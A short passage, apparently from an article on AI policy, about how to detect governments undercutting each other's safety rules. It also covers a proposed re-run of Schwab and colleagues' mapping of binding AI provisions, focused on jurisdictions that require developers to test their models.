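If a government relaxed a safety rule and then gained an earlier product launch or a new laboratory at a stricter neighbour's expense, that would be evidence of undercutting. Researchers could look for such cases in companies' launch dates and investment decisions, but they would have to separate the effect of safety rules from that of taxes, energy prices and export controls, which also influence where companies invest.

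Schwab and colleagues suggest repeating their mapping after twelve months. By then Australia should have published its bill, and California's legislators will have voted on at least some of Newsom's proposals. A higher count of binding provisions would not by itself show that rules are spreading, because governments can add duties for platforms and banks without adding any for developers. The most useful figure would be the number of jurisdictions outside the EU that legally require developers to test their models. In July 2026 there was at most one.
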